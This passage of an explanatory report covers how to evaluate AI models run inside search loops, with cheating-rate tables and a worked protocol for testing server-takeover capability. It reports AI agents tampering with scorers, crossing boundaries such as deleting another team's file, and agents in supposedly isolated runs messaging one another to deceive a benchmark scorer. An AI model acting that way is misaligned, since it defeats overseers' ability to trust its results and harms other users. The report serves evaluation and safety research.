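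Some models cheat often without any outer search. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test and gives further results. The last two columns below show the probability of at least one cheat in repeated runs if the runs are independent and have the same cheating rate.

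| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least one cheat in 10 runs | At least one cheat in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last two models cheated in most runs, so search is not needed to explain their results. But Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than the definition of an exploit used here. It includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

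The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% rate as Claude Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one cheat in ten independent runs ranges from 11% to 56%.

AISI found frequent cheating in its cyber tests too. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures because the tasks and definitions differ.

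### Capability and tendency can change separately

A model that is better at cheating doesn't necessarily cheat more. AISI attributes cheating largely to the details of how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability" (quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

The prompt can also change how often a model cheats without changing its weights. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that Dreadnode, a security company, tested 22 models on 23 cyber tasks. Stricter instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models presumably could still cheat, so the instructions changed their tendency to cheat rather than their capability. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, but this could be chance, because the study ran each combination of model, task and prompt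 only once, for a total of 1,518 runs.

A tendency to cheat also distorts measurements of capability. In the same study, when models were not given the added instructions, they passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. This gap appeared in single runs, before any search could select the cheats.

A high rate of cheating doesn't show that a model knows it is doing wrong. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

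### Whether runs are independent

The 55% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that its cheating rate is 0.8% on every task and that no run affects another. An average can hide one bad task, as in the earlier example of ten tasks. If the model cheated in 20% of runs on one task and never on the other 24, its average rate would still be 0.8%, but 100 runs of a randomly chosen task would include a cheat only 4% of the time.

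The rate of cheating can also change with task difficulty. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable. People tend to use large searches on problems that a single attempt can't solve, so a rate measured on ordinary tasks may underestimate how often models cheat on those problems.

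Runs also affect one another when agents can read each other's work, as Vaid's networks showed. Suppose 100 agents work one after another. Each cheats with probability 0.8% until one has cheated, and 44% afterwards, the rate in those networks for agents with a cheating neighbour. The chance of at least one cheat is still 55%, the same as for independent runs, because the first cheat must happen without an example to copy. But the expected number of cheats rises from 0.8 to about 14.

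Agents in supposedly separate runs sometimes communicate. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer. A rate calculated by treating them as 1,200 independent runs could have been a badly wrong estimate of what one isolated agent would do.

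## What an evaluation of a model with search should specify

Suppose a developer must decide whether a new model needs stronger protections against misuse than its current model. The developer mainly worries that a small criminal group will run the new model in a search and use the results to take over company servers. Readers would learn very little from a headline such as "48% success with search", because the same model could score very differently with a different budget, search method or evaluator.

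The developer therefore makes these choices before testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this preregistration and considers it best practice. Testers document and review the planned experiments, and draft the report of the results, before they start working on the model. This makes it harder to try several set-ups and publish only the one with the most convenient result. The developer and its results are invented, but any test of a model with search involves the same choices.

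### The attacker and the budget

The developer assumes that the group can spend $1,000 on computing for each server it attacks, has a copy of the server's software to practise on, and has ordinary programming skills. It decides to strengthen the new model's protections if the model takes over at least a third of the test servers within that budget. A tester with no particular attacker in mind could make a model look safe by using a budget that any criminal could exceed, or dangerous by using one that only a government could afford.

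Realistic budgets vary widely between attackers. Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes two kinds of attacker for chemical and biological weapons. For known types of weapon, the attackers are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds. For novel weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Most of the first group could not afford a $100,000 search, which would be a minor expense for the second.

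One objection to any such test is that elicitation has no natural limit. If a search fails at $1,000, the developer could try $10,000, or hire better engineers. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, add that people have sometimes found hidden capabilities in models long after release.

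Specifying an attacker gives the developer a question it can finish answering, although it doesn't remove this problem. The developer can find out roughly what a group with $1,000 per server could do with current methods. Its report shouldn't suggest that the evaluation shows what the model could do with unlimited effort, which the developer can't find out.

### The search method and its full cost

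The developer compares three methods: a single attempt, 100 independent attempts, and an evolutionary search that produces about 50 candidates. An independent attempt costs $10. An evolved candidate costs $20 because its prompt is longer, so both searches cost $1,000. If both produced 100 candidates, the evolutionary search would cost twice as much.

The single attempts show how much of the result depends on search, and the independent attempts show whether evolution achieves more than plain repetition at the same cost. The developer uses all three methods with both models, because a gain from evolution with one model may not occur with the other.

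The cost should include everything the attacker would have to pay for. McFadyen and colleagues left the tokens used by judge models out of their budgets, which is reasonable when the judge only measures the result. But if a search uses a judge to choose which candidates to keep, an attacker would have to pay for the judge too. Judging thousands of candidates could cost more than generating them.

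The developer also records the date, model version, scaffold, reasoning settings and token limits, and whether the model's safeguards were on. Small losses from poor settings can compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's capability, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains. They acknowledge that real settings interact, so one may make up for another.

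Another objection is that the result partly measures the tester's skill. An experienced engineer will write better prompts and a more useful evaluator, which matters especially in evolutionary search. The developer can make the comparison between its two models fairer by having the same engineers spend two weeks on each. It is harder to know how the engineers compare with the criminals. Independent sampling depends less on skill, so another team should be able to reproduce that part of the result fairly closely.

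The engineers also need to develop the search on servers that aren't in the final test, or they may tune it to the test. The International Network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. The developer has 200 practice servers, so it uses four for first experiments, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test.

### Feedback and selection

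The criminals can try each attack on their own copy of the software and see how far it gets, so after every attempt the evaluator returns whether the attack worked and a score for partial progress. The search can use the evaluator as often as its budget allows.

If the attacker could target only a live server, the test would have to allow just a few attempts and end the first time one is detected. The evaluation should also specify what feedback the search gets and how often, so that the developer doesn't give it more or less information than the attacker would have.

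The selection rule determines which candidate counts as the result. The evolutionary search stops at the first attack that the evaluator accepts. The developer runs all 100 independent attempts and counts the server as taken over if any of them succeeds, because the criminals could check every attack on their own copy of the server. If they could not check, the developer would need a rule for picking one attack without knowing which ones worked.

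### A second evaluator and a human review

The first evaluator accepts an attack if it obtains a secret text stored on the server. A candidate might get the text without taking over the server, for example if someone left a copy in the test environment. The developer audits the evaluator before the test, as BenchJack did with benchmarks, but an audit can miss flaws.

The evaluation therefore adds a second evaluator, which runs on a separate machine and records who had control of the server. The search never receives the second evaluator's verdicts, and the two evaluators work in different ways so that they are unlikely to share a flaw.

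The engineers then read every winning attack. They also read a sample of the failures, as the International Network recommends, because a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction can make a capable model fail.

### The results

The first evaluator accepts the new model's evolutionary attacks on 31 of the 50 servers, or 62%. The second evaluator rejects nine of these, and the engineers find that all nine used a copy of the secret text left in a shared folder. That leaves 22 genuine successes, or 44%.

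The other nine searches shouldn't be counted as failures, because the criminals wouldn't have had that shared folder. Each of those searches stopped when it found an exploit, with part of its budget unused. The developer deletes the copies of the text, removes the exploits from the archives and lets the nine searches continue. Two of them succeed, which brings the total to 24 servers, or 48%. The engineers make the same correction for the current model.

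The table shows the share of servers that each model genuinely took over within each budget. The last column also gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and method | $10 | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, independent attempts | 0.8% | 5% | 9% | 12% (6–24%) |
| Current model, evolutionary search | – | 2% | 6% | 14% (7–26%) |
| New model, independent attempts | 2.0% | 10% | 17% | 24% (14–37%) |
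| New model, evolutionary search | – | 4% | 20% | 48% (35–61%) |

The $10 column shows the average success rate of a single attempt, and both models look almost harmless there. The new model's measured success rate for 100 attempts is 24%, far below the 87% the developer would predict by applying the coverage formula to its 2% single-attempt rate. The formula overestimates because the successes were concentrated on 12 servers, and the model never succeeded on the other 38.

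With independent attempts, the new model gained control of twice as many servers as the current model, but fewer than a third of the total. Evolutionary search raised the new model's share well above a third and barely helped the current model. If the developer had tested only independent sampling, it would probably have decided that the new model didn't need stronger protections.

The gain from evolution is unlikely to be luck. Both methods attacked the same 50 servers with the new model, and on 16 of them only one method succeeded. Evolution was the successful method on 14 of those. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 240 tests.

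A curve of performance against budget shows more than a single score. For the new model, evolution did worse than independent attempts on a $100 budget but much better on a $1,000 budget. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of such a curve matter, because the high end shows what well-funded attackers could achieve and the low end shows how accessible a capability is to everyone else. The evolutionary curve was still rising steeply at $1,000, so it fails the plateau test and gives only a lower bound on what a bigger search could do.

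The developer calculates the intervals as if the 50 servers were a random sample of similar ones. The sample size is the number of servers, because 5,000 attempts on 50 servers aren't 5,000 independent observations. The intervals don't account for differences between practice servers and real ones, or between the developer's engineers and the criminals.

These results would justify the following sentence in a safety report:

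> In December 2026, we tested our new and current models in an evolutionary search on 50 unseen practice servers, with $1,000 of computing per server, a private copy of the target software and two weeks of tuning. The new model took over 24 servers (48%, 95% interval 35–61%), and the current model took over 7 (14%, 95% interval 7–26%). The new model's success rate was still rising at that budget.

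The results wouldn't justify a claim that the model can take over 48% of company servers, since real companies have staff who may notice an attack. They also wouldn't show how much of the success is due to the model rather than the search. Dividing the credit with Shapley values would give a number, but the developer doesn't need one to decide on protections.

### What the test costs

The four searches on 50 servers cost at most $200,000. The developer can calculate the figures for 1, 10 and 30 attempts from the 100 independent attempts at no extra cost. If it only needs to know whether the new model crosses the threshold, it can start with the new model's evolutionary search, which costs up to $50,000, and run the others only if it wants to understand the result.

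Expense is a much more serious objection when the attacker is rich. A search that costs $1 million would cost $50 million to repeat on 50 tasks. The developer might run it on five tasks instead, but three successes out of five would give a 95% interval of 23% to 88% for the success rate. It could also run cheaper searches and extrapolate, but it might miss a result that appears only at the full budget. Tail forecasting carries the same risk when a search adapts to earlier results.

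The International Network says it is still an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice. Until this is settled, a developer that can't run the full test should state the largest budget it tried and compare it with the attacker's budget. A test at 1% of the attacker's budget may still be useful, but readers need to know the percentage.

### When prices fall

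A budget in dollars also goes out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two.

This means a search that costs $13,000 today would fit the criminal group's $1,000 budget in a year. A developer that wants its result to hold for a year should test at about $13,000 per server, while about $3,600 would be enough for six months. Alternatively, it could test at $1,000 and promise to repeat the test soon.

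The estimate is only a rough guide to any one model. It concerns the cost of a given level of performance, which people can presumably reduce by switching to newer models as well as by paying less for an old one, so the price of the developer's own model may fall more slowly. Costs may also fall at a different rate for cyberattacks than for the benchmarks Epoch AI studied.

If a danger threshold describes what an attacker can afford, a model can cross it without changing, because falling prices let more people carry out the attack. A threshold set in tokens or attempts would not reflect falling prices. The developer should report tokens and attempts as well as dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost later.

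Anthropic already includes cost in one of its thresholds. Under its 2026 policy, one way for its models to reach the threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If models could already do the work at 50 times the cost, they would reach the threshold after a tenfold fall in prices, which would take about 11 months at Epoch AI's rate.

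### What developers' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) went into more detail on elicitation than the current policy. Researchers had to show that they couldn't get dangerous results from a model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to check that results reflected the model's capabilities and not problems with the test, which is a good reason to look for exploits.

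Under that policy, a model was also due for another comprehensive assessment once six months of improvements in elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it could not measure them directly. Researchers also had to forecast informally how much results would improve from further training and elicitation before the next assessment.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no rule on scaffolding, the number of samples or inference compute. It requires a risk report every three to six months that covers evaluations of each model's capabilities, and it requires external review in some cases. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may well test its models with large searches, but outsiders can't tell from the policy whether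 it will.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced this with matching the expected efforts of potential attackers, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. The change also makes sense because a fixed percentage depends on how much the developer spends on its model rather than on how much an attacker can spend on a search.

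However, it is easier to fall short of a general rule without anyone noticing. An October 2024 review on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) found that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods such as best-of-N. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, the company plans to run cheap automated evaluations often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. This schedule suits search well because a developer could run single attempts on every new model version and save large searches for the deep dives.

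OpenAI also judges danger by what a model can do as part of a larger system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. These rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

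Shah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's own staff do the main elicitation work. If the evaluation stated its search budget, readers could compare the staff's effort with a bad actor's.

The EU's code of practice sets broader standards. The International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a model with search, these standards plausibly cover much of the developer's protocol. The result has internal validity only if the successes are genuine, which is why the protocol has a second evaluator. External validity depends on whether the budget and feedback match those of a real attacker. Another team can reproduce the result only if it knows the search method, settings and selection rule. The recital on foreseeable software and computing resources also supports such a protocol, but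 a developer still has to decide how many attempts these general standards require.

### How specific the commitments are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best commitments from all 12 would have scored 54%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the part most relevant to testing, the median was 17% and the combined developer would have scored 39%.

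The study scored companies' written promises, and a developer may test more thoroughly than it promises. Anthropic was also scored before it rewrote its framework in 2026. Still, the low scores show that outsiders could rarely use a framework to predict how a company would test its models or respond to the results.

According to the study, California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This may give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises a search with 10,000 attempts would clearly break its promise by running 5,000. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to make a realistic effort.

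### Guidance and published research

AISI's elicitation protocol gives more guidance than most frameworks on how to run an elicitation experiment. Under it, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and carry out a pilot study. They also report negative results, which helps others see how much effort went into finding a successful method. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. It describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the more creative parts as evolving norms, so even a team that follows the protocol will have to use its own judgement.

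The International Network's guidance covers several other parts of the protocol, including uncertainty, complete logs and checks for cheating. It leaves agentic evaluations out of scope, though it says many of its practices also apply to them. Attacks on servers are agentic tasks, so the guidance doesn't fully cover the tests where a large search may matter most.

Published research often leaves out much simpler details. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 records of papers that evaluated language models, mostly for uses such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when the researchers tested the model. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Safety teams may keep better records, but these figures suggest that researchers won't report search budgets and query limits unless someone asks for them.

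Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, still a draft standard, which they want journals and funders to enforce. A checklist can show that a paper left out a setting, but not whether a better setting would have changed the result.

### Established practice and proposals

Some of the developer's choices follow existing guidance, while others have so far appeared mainly in research or remain proposals.

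| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Match the effort to a realistic attacker | Accepted principle, but budgets are rarely specific |
| Include best-of-N in elicitation | Standard method for AISI; missing from some of Anthropic's evaluations before October 2024 |
| Use separate servers for tuning and testing, report uncertainty and read transcripts | Established in official guidance |
| Repeat tests as methods improve | Anthropic's 2025 policy set a six-month interval; its 2026 policy requires regular risk reports |
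| Report results as a curve over compute | Used by AISI and recommended by McFadyen and colleagues for evaluations generally |
| Compare search methods at equal cost | Used in research on evolutionary search; a proposal for safety reports |
| Match feedback and query limits to the attacker | Studied by AISI in a simple form; a proposal for safety reports |
| Check winners with an evaluator hidden from the search | Used in some research; a proposal for safety reports |
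| Adjust the budget for falling prices | Proposal |

Developers could start reporting tokens and attempts, with prices and dates, almost immediately, because most testing software already logs tokens and attempts. Adding a second evaluator is harder because someone has to design a different way to recognise success, and open-ended tasks may have no good alternative to asking experts. Comparing search methods at equal cost requires little new engineering but can double the computing bill. A developer with limited money could reserve this comparison for models whose single-attempt or best-of-N results already come close to a threshold but, as the example shows, could then miss a model that improves sharply only with evolutionary search.
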